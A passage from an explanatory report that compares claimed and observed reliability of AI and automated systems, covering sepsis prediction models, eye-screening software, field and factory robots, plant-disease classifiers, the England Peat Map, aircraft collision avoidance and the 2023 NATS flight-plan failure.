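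Version 2 depends less on such clues. When Wong and colleagues counted only the time before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order, although this restriction may also have changed which patients the comparison included.

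The definition of sepsis can matter as much as the hospital. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores, for the same 198,494 encounters, with three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

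The share of wrongly ranked pairs is 15% under the first definition and 6% under the last, a factor of 2.5. That is more than the gap between claim and result for version 1. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found that even small differences in how researchers apply Sepsis-3 can markedly change a model's measured performance (*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*).

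Some of version 1's apparent failure may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers who measured an AUROC of 0.63 said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Different definitions cannot explain the differences among Wong and colleagues' four sites, since all four used Sepsis-3. But Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics, so local ordering habits influence who is recorded as having sepsis.

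The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.86 uses the highest score from each hospital stay. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. The per-stay figure looks better partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner and have less time to set off a false alarm. A buyer comparing two vendors' claims should first check that both used the same definition of sepsis and the same unit of counting.

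### Eye screening and unusable images

An earlier case from Thailand shows how a clinic's surroundings can stop a model from giving any answer. Google had built software that checked photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics.

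Google's screening software was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, and its designers had set it to reject poor photographs to maintain that accuracy. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only 10 people in two hours.

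Google's team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so the clinic no longer referred every such patient automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This human fallback spared some patients an unnecessary journey without any change to the model.

In later results from Thailand's national screening programme, the software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients, according to *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* gives the software's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detected, as 91.4%. A system can be highly accurate on the images it accepts and still reject a large share of images, so a reliability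 claim needs to include both its accuracy and its rejection rate.

A low rejection rate can mean that a system is accepting unusable images. In a more recent deployment at a community health centre in Moga, India, a different system accepted the photographs of 682 out of 686 eyes, or 99.5%. The figures in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* imply that it accepted 46 of the 50 eyes whose photographs human graders considered unusable. The system caught 78.9% of the cases that needed referral and only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The study doesn't establish that poor images caused the misses, but a system that rejects almost no images gives staff little warning of when to check for themselves.

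Image quality also depends on who takes the photograph. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reported that in a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, 42.5% of photographs from nine primary care sites were unusable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics with a trained photographer. Some unusable photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. *From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled sensitivity of 94% across 34 real-world studies, for usable images only. If disease is equally common in usable and unusable images, a system with that sensitivity would itself detect about 80% of cases in Temple's eye clinics and 54% in its primary care sites. A clinic can control this part of its environment by training its photographers or improving the lighting, but it has far less control over how ill its patients are.

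### A model that held up, and the case for local validation

Dutta and colleagues' model performed about equally well in very different hospitals. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC was 0.88 at two large academic centres, 0.90 at five community hospitals and 0.89 at two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Its performance also didn't decline over the study's five and a half months. But all nine hospitals belong to one organisation and use the same record system, and the model had trained on about 250,000 earlier encounters from that organisation. The result shows that one model can work in different kinds of hospital when its training data come from the same organisation, but not that it would do as well in an unrelated one.

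Many researchers conclude from the sepsis record that broad generalisability is the wrong goal. A model's performance depends on the patients, tests, habits and definitions where it is used, so a good result at one hospital is little evidence of how the model will perform at another, and each hospital should validate it on its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues titled a 2023 paper, which Wong and colleagues cite, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals at minimum to run a model silently before using it, to budget for continued monitoring, and to consider retraining it locally.

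The main objection is that small hospitals have too few patient encounters to do this. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning version 2. The two critical access hospitals had 11,215 between them during the study, so one of them alone would need nearly three years to collect enough, and by then its equipment or patients might have changed.

Sepsis cases are even scarcer. The two hospitals had 102 in total, or about 51 each. If an alert caught 60% of 51 cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 370 cases, or more than three years at one hospital. A small hospital also needs someone to extract the data and decide which patients had sepsis.

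The objection is strong against local retraining and finely chosen thresholds, but weaker against a basic check. Judging by Dutta and colleagues' results, the AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.04 with 51 cases. A check that precise could distinguish a model working at 0.89 from one that had fallen to version 1's 0.65, but it couldn't show whether the alert threshold should be 25 or 30.

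Evidence from other hospitals is also more useful to a small site than the strictest advocates of local validation allow. With a prediction interval from many similar hospitals, the site would know what to expect before it had any cases of its own, and could then check that expectation against its own results. The small hospitals at Mass General Brigham already benefit from pooled data, because the larger ones supplied most of the cases. An independent rural hospital would need a vendor or a group of similar hospitals to provide pooled data.

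## The record in ground robots and farming

Unlike a sepsis alert, which only has to interpret records, a ground robot has to interpret its surroundings and move through them. It can misread a scene, but it can also lose a track, drive out of radio range or sink into mud. Training on more varied images could reduce the misreadings, but it would not stop a track from coming off.

### Breakdowns in the field

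The classic evidence on field robots is 20 years old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined 10 studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) used in military work and urban search and rescue. One study came from the search of the World Trade Center ruins, and another followed 13 robots over two years. On average, the robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures arrive at a steady rate, a robot has a 72% chance of finishing a two-hour mission at the low end of that range and a 90% chance at the high end. According to *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), the range depends partly on which events count as failures.

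The causes of failure differed between studies. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on objects, caused 50% of failures in one study, and the control system caused 54% in another. Among failures caused by people, Carlson found more slips (the right plan, badly carried out) than mistakes (the wrong plan). Carlson and Murphy also list limited wireless range and too little bandwidth for video among the problems. People drove many of these robots remotely by watching a screen. The robots broke down every few working days even when a person was interpreting the video, so much of their unreliability had nothing to do with machine perception.

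The environment still mattered, because another common cause was a vehicle designed for a narrow range of conditions. Practitioners gave a similar account in *Results of the Survey* (2017), which asked them why robots fail. The survey's organisers left the environment off their list of causes because they did not consider it a defect in the robot, but respondents added it. Complex or changing environments received eight mentions, and the next most common addition, faults in drivers and operating systems, received three. These are opinions from a small group, but they were unprompted.

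Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, reports that manufacturers of factory robots claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, at least 2,000 times as long as the field robots lasted. Uniform surroundings can't explain the whole gap, because a factory arm is also bolted to the floor, has mains power and repeats the same movements. The manufacturers' figures may also count only breakdowns of the arm itself, and leave out other failures that stop production, such as a jammed part.

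### Kerbs

More recent robots drive themselves, so their records show perception errors. *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024) describes outdoor trials in which a safety driver took control of a ground robot whenever a collision seemed likely, about five times per robot in each experiment. Kerbs were the most common reason, especially when the robot approached from above, because the drop was hard to distinguish from a gentle slope. Poles and chairs also caused trouble.

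The robots spent only 1–3% of most experiments under manual control, but takeovers can be frequent even when they are short. Five takeovers totalling 36 seconds would take up 2% of a half-hour run, yet they would occur every six minutes on average. A robot that was "98% autonomous" by this measure would soon have a collision without a safety driver.

One experiment began beside a car park with many kerbs and a patio full of trees, poles and chairs, and it had significantly more takeovers. The site had more kinds of obstacle but also more of the hardest ones, so the result is better evidence that a larger share of hard obstacles causes failures than that diversity does. A car park with only kerbs would be very uniform and might have led to even more takeovers.

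Kerbs were still a problem in a later project, described in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025). Judging which ground was passable was a main bottleneck for the whole system. The ground robot struggled to detect drops and low obstacles, which limited the area it could explore safely, and it missed a kerb in one demonstration. The drone's map helped, although it marked some buildings as roads. The ground robot often detected these errors and changed course. Pavement delivery robots meet kerbs at most crossings, so a buyer should ask for their failure rate per kerb, including kerbs approached from above.

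### A humanoid on a car production line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a robot-control model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable for turning images and instructions into movement. A humanoid robot used the model in trials on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the matching container. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a success rate of 96% but adds that DeepMind had not disclosed the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line.

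Those omissions make the 96% hard to use. With 48 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could be from about 86% to over 99%. With 960 in 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%. It also matters whether a trial was one bracket or a whole container. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time and a container needs ten, it will fill only 66% of containers without an error. How often errors occur also depends on the robot's pace. At one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate means an error every 25 minutes. That is far more often than Carlson and Murphy's robots broke down, though a misplaced bracket is usually easier to fix than a broken track.

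Much stayed constant in this trial. The robot always did the same task with metal brackets, in an order set by the production schedule. The brackets lay loose in the bins, so their exact positions varied, but a car plant can keep out the public and most other surprises. The model also had a few weeks of additional training beforehand. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. The report doesn't give the size of that fall, which would directly measure the gap between a test and actual use.

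The same model did less well on some laboratory tasks. It closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Because the laboratory is also a controlled place, the differences are more likely to come from how hard each task is than from the factory being less varied. The previous model's results support this. On one version of the humanoid, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

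In the production-line trial, engineers picked one task and trained the robot for it, and the plant kept most other things fixed, so the trial can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of control. It shows that a general-purpose robot can do fairly well under those conditions, but it isn't evidence about how one would do in homes or on building sites.

### Training in more places

A better test would change diversity in measured steps and keep everything else the same. Two studies come close, but they vary the diversity of the training data, not of the places where the robot works.

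In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate simple tasks in up to 32 environments, with a different object in each. The researchers trained a robot arm on the recordings, then tested it in eight new environments with new objects. They gave it points for each completed step, with 1 as a perfect score.

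| Training environments | Score, pouring water | Score, placing a computer mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The shortfall from a perfect score roughly follows a power law. For the mouse task, the scores in the table give

1 − score = 1.26 × N<sup>−0.68</sup>,

where N is the number of training environments. Each doubling of N removes about 38% of the remaining shortfall. For pouring water, it removes about 33%.

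Lin and colleagues used the mouse relation to predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments. This extrapolates far beyond the 32 they tested, and the fit is loose. Going from 16 to 32 environments removed 62% of the shortfall, and if each further doubling did the same, about 140 would be enough. But some errors may remain however many environments the robot learns from, in which case it might never reach 0.99. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though six data points were too few to estimate how many errors would remain.

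The number of environments mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. About 220 demonstrations of the mouse task produced a score of 0.15 when they came from 2 environments and 0.70 when they came from 32. In a separate experiment with 16 environments, increasing the number of demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 did not improve the score. Varied data was also quick to collect. For two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, four people collected all the data in an afternoon.

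With 32 training environments, the robot completed between 85% and 92.5% of attempts at the four tasks. At one test site, however, it managed to pour water in only two of five attempts (40%). Even if the true success rate were 85% everywhere, there would be about a 19% chance of a result that poor at one or more of the eight sites. Five attempts per site are enough to estimate an average across sites, but too few to tell whether a particular kitchen or office is a problem.

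The claim of "any environment" also has limits. The arm stood on a table that people moved from place to place, the objects were always within its reach, and the robot made its pouring motion with the bottle capped. A robot meant to carry hot soup through a crowded café would need a different test.

The company Physical Intelligence did a similar experiment in homes for *π0.5* (2025). The researchers trained versions of one model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct training examples for each version. They tested the robots in mock homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The researchers plotted the scores but did not fit an equation to them.

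The study's most useful comparison was between a model trained in 104 other locations and one trained in the test homes themselves. The first did about as well as the second, so the usual drop in performance in an unfamiliar home had almost disappeared for these tasks. This result also depended on training data from other types of robot, laboratory tasks and the web. Without those sources, performance was significantly worse, even for a model that had trained in the test homes.

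A model that matches one trained on site can still make mistakes. The robot had trouble with some drawer handles and cabinets, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It could also stray from its task and open and close the same drawer several times. Training in more homes might help with unfamiliar handles, but if a cabinet is too stiff for the robot to open, either the robot must be stronger or the cabinet must be replaced.

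These two studies suggest changing the hypothesis to account for training data. Diversity in training reduces the penalty that diversity in use imposes, so the gap should depend on how much of a setting's variety the training data missed. The studies don't test whether more varied sites have larger gaps, because every version of a model faced the same test environments. They do give buyers a reason to ask how many sites the training data came from. A vendor's 10,000 hours of data could come from 5 buildings or 500, and the number of buildings is likely to be more informative than the hours.

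### Plant disease and the held-out image

Farming has one of the best-known examples of an accuracy claim that did not hold for new data. In 2016, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained a neural network on a public collection of leaf photographs to recognise 26 diseases across 14 crops. It correctly classified 99.35% of held-out images from the same collection, but only about 31% of images from other sources. The error rate rose about 105-fold, from 0.65% to about 69%, compared with 2.2-fold at most among Epic's hospital tools.

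The network had learned something, since guessing among its 38 categories would have been right less than 3% of the time. But the held-out images came from the same collection as the training images, and most showed a single leaf against a plain background. A leaf on a living plant has other leaves behind it, is unevenly lit and may have soil on it. The 99.35% accuracy was correct for the collection, but it would have badly misled a grower who expected the same accuracy in the field.

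The way a developer splits the data can create the same illusion on real farms. Suppose a company has 1,000 weed images from each of ten farms and holds out a random 20% for testing. For every test image, the model has seen about 800 others from the same farm, with the same soil, camera and crop variety. Holding out two whole farms would provide the same number of test images and a much more useful test, because the model would not have seen those farms. It would still not cover a new season, so the company should also train on one year and test on the next.

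Lin and colleagues followed this principle by scoring their robot only in places that were new to it. Their 90% is lower than 99.35%, but it is a much better guide to performance at the next site.

### The England Peat Map

In May 2025 Natural England, the government's adviser on the natural environment, published a map of England's peat. Peat stores a lot of carbon, so its location affects where public money and restoration projects go. Machine-learning models predicted the soil across the country from satellite data, geology and more than 300,000 field survey points. Natural England's *A new peat map for England* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of more than 95% for the extent of peaty soil and 94% for vegetation.

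Farmers soon found mistakes in the peat map. In Farmers Weekly's *Flawed peat map risks land use and funding mistakes*, Dartmoor farmer Cat Frampton describes checking her land and finding rock, water and shadows marked as peat. The Moorland Association, which represents moorland managers, said its members had found "major inaccuracies". The National Farmers' Union was more cautious and said it was checking the map with its members (NFU's *Accurate baseline data ‘essential’ for new peatland map*).

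Both sides could be right, because peat is rare. The map shows 11,047 km² of peaty soil, about 8.5% of England. If that total is roughly correct, a map showing no peat would be right for more than 90% of the country. If the map were right for exactly 95% of England's 130,000 km², it would be wrong for 6,500 km². If half of that were false peat and half were missed peat, about 29% of the area marked as peat would be wrong. This is an illustration, not an estimate of the map's real error, because the survey points were not a random sample of England and the stated accuracy is "over" 95%. But a map can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about much of the land it marks as peat. To judge whether a field marked as peat really is peat, a farmer needs the map's positive predictive value (here, the share of mapped peat that is real), preferably for similar land nearby.

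The map also uses a low threshold. Hunt, Webb and colleagues (2025) explain in the *England Peat Map User Guide* that the map marks a 10-metre square as peaty if the model gives a probability of at least 40%. If the probabilities are accurate, up to 60% of the squares at the threshold will have no peaty soil. This can be reasonable for a national survey meant to avoid missing peat, but it is less reasonable for deciding whether one farmer qualifies for a payment. Anyone making that decision should look at the separate map of probabilities.

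The guide says the predictions are stronger for regions and counties than for individual sites, because many errors cancel out over a large area. If the model marks one hectare too many on one farm and one too few on the next, the two errors cancel out in the county total, but both farmers have a wrong map. The guide also says that the predictions are weaker in the lowlands, where there were fewer measurements of peat depth, and that some areas have confident but wrong predictions.

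Frampton, who had spoken to scientists involved in the map, blamed too little testing in places without peat. That would be a case of untested conditions, since a model that has seen few examples of limestone may not be able to distinguish it from peat. The explanation is plausible, but it is second-hand. The shadows may be a separate problem. The map's bare peat layer relies on aerial photographs of the uplands, where a dark patch can be either bare soil or shade. The 95% figure describes a different layer, the one for peaty soil, so a limestone outcrop marked as peat would count against it, but a shadow wrongly marked as bare peat on peaty ground would not.

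The complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate either, because people who check their own land rarely write to a newspaper when the map is right. Some also have a stake in the result, since the government invited people to use the map in a consultation on heather burning. A fair check would take soil cores from randomly chosen fields in the area marked as peat, with separate samples for uplands and lowlands.

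People can misidentify soil even from cores. *England Peat Map Technical Supplement to the Final Report* (Kratz, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality checks led the team to reject or change 38% of its soil surveys. Laboratory tests corrected a misidentified soil profile in 953 of 1,747 samples (55%). Surveyors mostly sent in peaty or doubtful soils, so this figure overstates their usual error rate, but trained people clearly find it hard to judge by hand whether a soil contains the required 20% of organic matter. A farmer could make the same mistake about dark soil but would be unlikely to misidentify a rock.

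A smaller uncertainty is that the published map's accuracy may differ from the reported figure. The team measured accuracy on held-out data, then retrained the models for soil extent and depth on all the data without testing them again. The published map is probably at least as accurate as the tested one, because more training data usually helps.

The more serious problem came when other organisations reused the map. Farmers Weekly reports that the Forestry Commission built it into its own tools and that the national Land Use Framework refers to it, without clear warnings about individual sites. Natural England had said that the map applied to broad areas and that any particular site needed local evidence, but a user who sees only a coloured square in a different tool has no way of knowing that.

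### Mud, wear and lost signal

Wrong squares on a map and missed kerbs are both errors of interpretation. A working farm robot can also fail in other ways, and its owner has to separate interpretation errors from other failures to know whether more training data would help. The table shows an invented failure log for a weeding robot over 100 hours.

| Cause | Original farm | Same farm, after training on more farms | Wetter farm, original training |
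|---|---|---|---|
| Mistook a crop plant for a weed | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Worn or broken part | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stuck in mud | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Lost signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours between failures | 10 | 12.5 | 7.1 |

Training on more farms halves the recognition errors but lengthens the time between failures by only a quarter. On the wetter farm, the robot recognises plants just as well but fails 40% more often. Comparing crop images from the two farms would not have predicted the extra failures, but comparing soil moisture might have. A diversity score for a ground robot therefore has to include ground conditions such as soil moisture.

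Some failures are hard to classify. Mud on a camera lens can make a robot mistake a crop for a weed, which the log will record as a recognition error. A person who knows the crop can check the recorded image. If they can identify the plant, the model is at fault and better training may help. If mud hides the plant, the robot needs a lens wiper. Lost signal causes a similar problem. When a robot can't identify a plant, stops to ask for help and gets no reply, the failure may have two causes, the recognition problem and the gap in radio coverage.

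Mechanical failures can also be quicker to fix than recognition failures. In two of the data sets that Carlson examined, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on site. A farmer can free a stuck wheel or replace a belt and have the robot working again the same morning. But if the robot can't recognise a new variety of lettuce, it will make the same mistake in every row until somebody retrains the model or takes the robot off that field.

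## The record in air traffic and shipping

Aviation authorities can standardise much of what happens in controlled airspace, whereas a farmer can't standardise mud or weeds. Shipping is uniform in a different way, because much of the ocean is empty, although hardly anyone directs the ships that cross it.

### How aviation limits what can happen

Almost every airline flight has a filed plan, so controllers know its route, aircraft type and expected times before it arrives. Pilots and controllers use standard phrases, and pilots repeat each instruction so the controller can catch a mistake. In most radar-controlled airspace away from airports, controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Large aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system and a transponder that reports identity and altitude. If a control centre can't cope with the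 traffic, it can limit how many flights enter its airspace.

These rules reduce variety and make the remaining variety easier to measure. Because radar tracks nearly all aircraft in controlled airspace, researchers can estimate how often two aircraft approach each other at a given speed and angle. They can then work out each kind of encounter's share of total exposure, which is much harder to do for city streets or hospital wards.

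### Testing collision avoidance on simulated encounters

The current collision-avoidance system on large aircraft, TCAS II, follows fixed rules. Its successor, ACAS Xa, part of the ACAS X family, uses a table that engineers compute in advance. For each combination of relative position and speed, the table lists the best advice, such as "climb" or "descend", allowing for the chance that either aircraft changes course. In flight, the system looks up the advice and the pilot follows it.

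Mid-air collisions are far too rare for anyone to test such a system by flying and waiting. Engineers use a statistical model of encounters instead:

1. They search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that passed close to each other.
2. They fit a model to those encounters, covering altitudes, speeds, angles, climb rates and how these change from second to second.
3. They draw new encounters from the model, including many that are closer than anything in the recordings.
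4. They simulate each encounter without the system and then with it, adding sensor errors and a delay before the pilot reacts.
5. They count near collisions, usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and weight each encounter by how often it should occur.

The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it.

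Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 equally likely simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 40 of those still occur, and its advice causes 10 new ones. The risk ratio is 50/1,000, or 0.05. Reporting the 10 separately is useful because those aircraft would have passed safely without the advice.

The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes a test of this kind for EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. Its encounter model adapts an American one to Europe, using over 12 million flight hours of European radar data. The simulated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, roughly 2,500 times as many as in the radar data.

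The extra hours reduce chance error in the simulation, but they can't correct a mistake in the model. If one kind of encounter happens once per 100 million flight hours, there is an 89% chance that 12 million hours of recordings contain no example of it. The model can still generate some unrecorded encounters by combining a climb from one recording with a turn from another, but it can't generate a manoeuvre that no recorded aircraft made.

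The traffic can also change after the test. The open-source project Airspace Encounter Models notes that drones raise new considerations, including lower operating altitudes. Their flights also aren't random, since a drone inspecting a railway follows the track and hobbyists gather over parks. Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in 2% of today's dangerous encounters but in 20% of those involving drones. If drones come to make up 5% of dangerous encounters, the overall failure rate rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though the system performs no worse in either type of encounter. An operator therefore needs to compare the encounter model with new radar data regularly, though drones that radar can't detect will also be missing from that comparison.

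### AI in the control room

In 2026, AI was entering air traffic control mainly in an advisory role. In September the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began an $875 million programme that is meant to improve the flow of flights across the country. Critics doubt that it will fix the system's more serious troubles, as Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Air Space Intelligence is building the software, and its chief executive has tried to address public anxiety about it (Rose (2026), in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*).

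Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would enter the airspace gradually and stay under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Virginia congressman Don Beyer was worried about the rollout at airports around Washington, D.C., but told Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries.

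If controllers keep the final decision, a poor suggestion from an efficiency tool should usually cause delays rather than make flights less safe. But a tool that sends too many flights through one sector could reduce safety by overloading the controller there, so a claim about such a tool should cover controllers' workload as well as delays.

Britain's Project Bluebird is more ambitious. NATS, the country's main air traffic control company, is working with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on AI agents that could direct aircraft themselves. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, the purpose is to help controllers manage extra demand. The researchers assess the agents in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of real airspace, with tests based on the basic course for trainee controllers. Aerospace America describes a shadow trial planned for 2026, in which an agent would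 receive live information about aircraft and decide what it would do, while human controllers continued to direct the traffic.

A shadow trial is safe, but it can show only part of an agent's performance. Suppose the agent would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right. From then on, the agent sees traffic shaped by the controller's decision, so the trial can't show whether the agent's own plan would have worked. The digital twin can, if its simulated pilots and aircraft behave like real ones.

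The digital twin is already in use, though for assessing people. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on it to assess trainee controllers, which was the platform's first use in live recruitment (NATS, 2026).

EASA sorts machine-learning systems into those that assist a person, those that work in a team with one, and those that act more independently. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two groups. Collision avoidance is the automation with the most direct safety role, since pilots are expected to follow its advice even when it conflicts with a controller's instructions. But ACAS Xa, a collision avoidance system, uses a table that is fixed before flight and doesn't learn from traffic. Air traffic control's excellent safety record is therefore the result of work by people and conventional software, and can't yet be used to compare the claimed and observed reliability of AI.

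### Accents and radio noise

Speech recognition is one of the more practical uses of AI for air traffic controllers. Software can transcribe an instruction and enter it in the controller's display. If it also transcribes the pilot's reply, it can check the reply for mistakes.

Standard phrases make air traffic radio speech easier to transcribe than ordinary conversation, although controllers and pilots both depart from them when busy. Voices and sound quality also vary. A control centre has a fairly small group of controllers, who speak into good microphones in a quiet room. Pilots come from many countries and speak over engine noise on a radio channel that can clip the start of a message, so their speech is usually harder to recognise. A system tuned at one airport may do worse at another with a different mix of airlines.

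Small error rates add up over a message. If a recogniser gets 95% of words right and errors are independent, it will transcribe only 54% of 12-word instructions perfectly. At 99%, the figure is 89%. The word error rate also counts all word errors equally, although losing "good morning" is harmless and changing one digit of an altitude could be dangerous. A buyer should ask how often the software gets the call sign, the type of instruction and the number all correct.

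Mistakes in pilots' replies are uncommon, so software that checks them can raise many false alarms for each real mistake. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is wrong and the software catches every one. If it also flags 2% of correct replies, controllers get about two false alarms for each real mistake. If unfamiliar accents raise that rate to 15%, controllers get about 15. Rejecting any call sign that doesn't belong to an aircraft on the radar can help the software avoid false alarms.

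### One flight plan on 28 August 2023

The clearest example of a rare input causing a uniform system to fail involved conventional software, not AI. The software, FPRSA-R, converted European-format flight plans for Britain's older flight-data system. NATS says in its final report on the incident that FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without causing a delay. At 95% confidence, that record was still compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 5 million plans, or about one failure every 20 months.

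At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, the software received a plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. As The Independent reported, the route included two waypoints with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in northern France. The plan held the route as filed and a fuller list of points along it. To extract the British part of the route, the software had to find where the flight would leave UK airspace:

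1. The exit point was on the fuller list but absent from the filed route, so the software looked for a nearby point to use instead.
2. It chose Deauville, just beyond the exit, and searched the filed route for "DVL".
3. Deauville was absent from the filed route too, but Devils Lake was there, and the software matched the wrong place.
4. The British section now ended in North Dakota, before it had begun. The software couldn't process this route and shut itself down.

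NATS lists six attributes that the plan needed for this to happen. Without any one of them, the software would have handled it normally.

A backup system with separate hardware, power and data feeds then took over, but it ran the same logic on the same plan and also shut down. The sequence took less than 20 seconds. Duplicate hardware protects against a broken disk or a power cut, but two copies of the same program will usually make the same mistake.

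Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. The automatic system handled more than 800 an hour at peak times. Stored data covered the next four hours of flights, but grew less accurate as plans changed. NATS first limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand, and by 13:00 had cut this to 30, or about 6% if demand had stayed the same. (The limits applied only to departures from 44 European and neighbouring countries, so long-haul flights kept arriving.)

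Engineers restarted the software and later the hardware, but neither worked because the same message kept returning. The log didn't identify the flight plan responsible. NATS called the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure, and by 12:58 the manufacturer was directing staff to move the bad message into a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

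NATS found no flight safety events resulting from the failure, so shutting down instead of passing on a doubtful route did protect aircraft. But 300,000 people had flights cancelled and another 400,000 were delayed, according to an independent review's interim report, as described by The Independent. That is one disrupted passenger for every 21 of the 15 million flight plans, a much less impressive figure than one failure in 15 million.

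NATS had written a guide to the conversion that included a step for this situation, but the manufacturer missed that step when writing the code. NATS correctly points out that nobody can test every combination of attributes, and argues that the testing was therefore reasonable. But a line-by-line check of the code against the guide could have found the omission without testing millions of combinations.

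The decision to halt all processing is also open to criticism. NATS says the software can't ignore a difficult plan, because controllers need data on every aircraft. But setting one plan aside for a person to enter is different from ignoring it, and the eventual recovery relied on separating the bad message from the others. If the software had been able to set the plan aside at 08:32, the failure might have affected only one flight. Airlines UK, which represents British carriers, called NATS's basic resilience planning "wholly inadequate".

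### Open sea, coasts and ports

A ship may have hours to respond to another vessel on the open ocean, but near land it has minutes or less and must also deal with shallow water, currents, ferries, tugs and small boats without transponders. An average over the whole voyage can hide this difference.

Suppose a cargo ship spends 240 hours at sea and 12 hours near ports, and its navigation system fails 0.1 times per 1,000 hours at sea and 5 times per 1,000 hours near ports. The overall failure rate is 0.33 per 1,000 hours, and 71% of the failures happen near ports. On a coastal ferry that spends half its time near ports, the same system would fail 2.55 times per 1,000 hours, nearly eight times as often. A record from years of ocean crossings would therefore be poor evidence of the system's reliability on a ferry.

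Help is far away on the open sea, so a failed pump that a port engineer could replace in an hour may end an uncrewed voyage.

### What went wrong on uncrewed vessels

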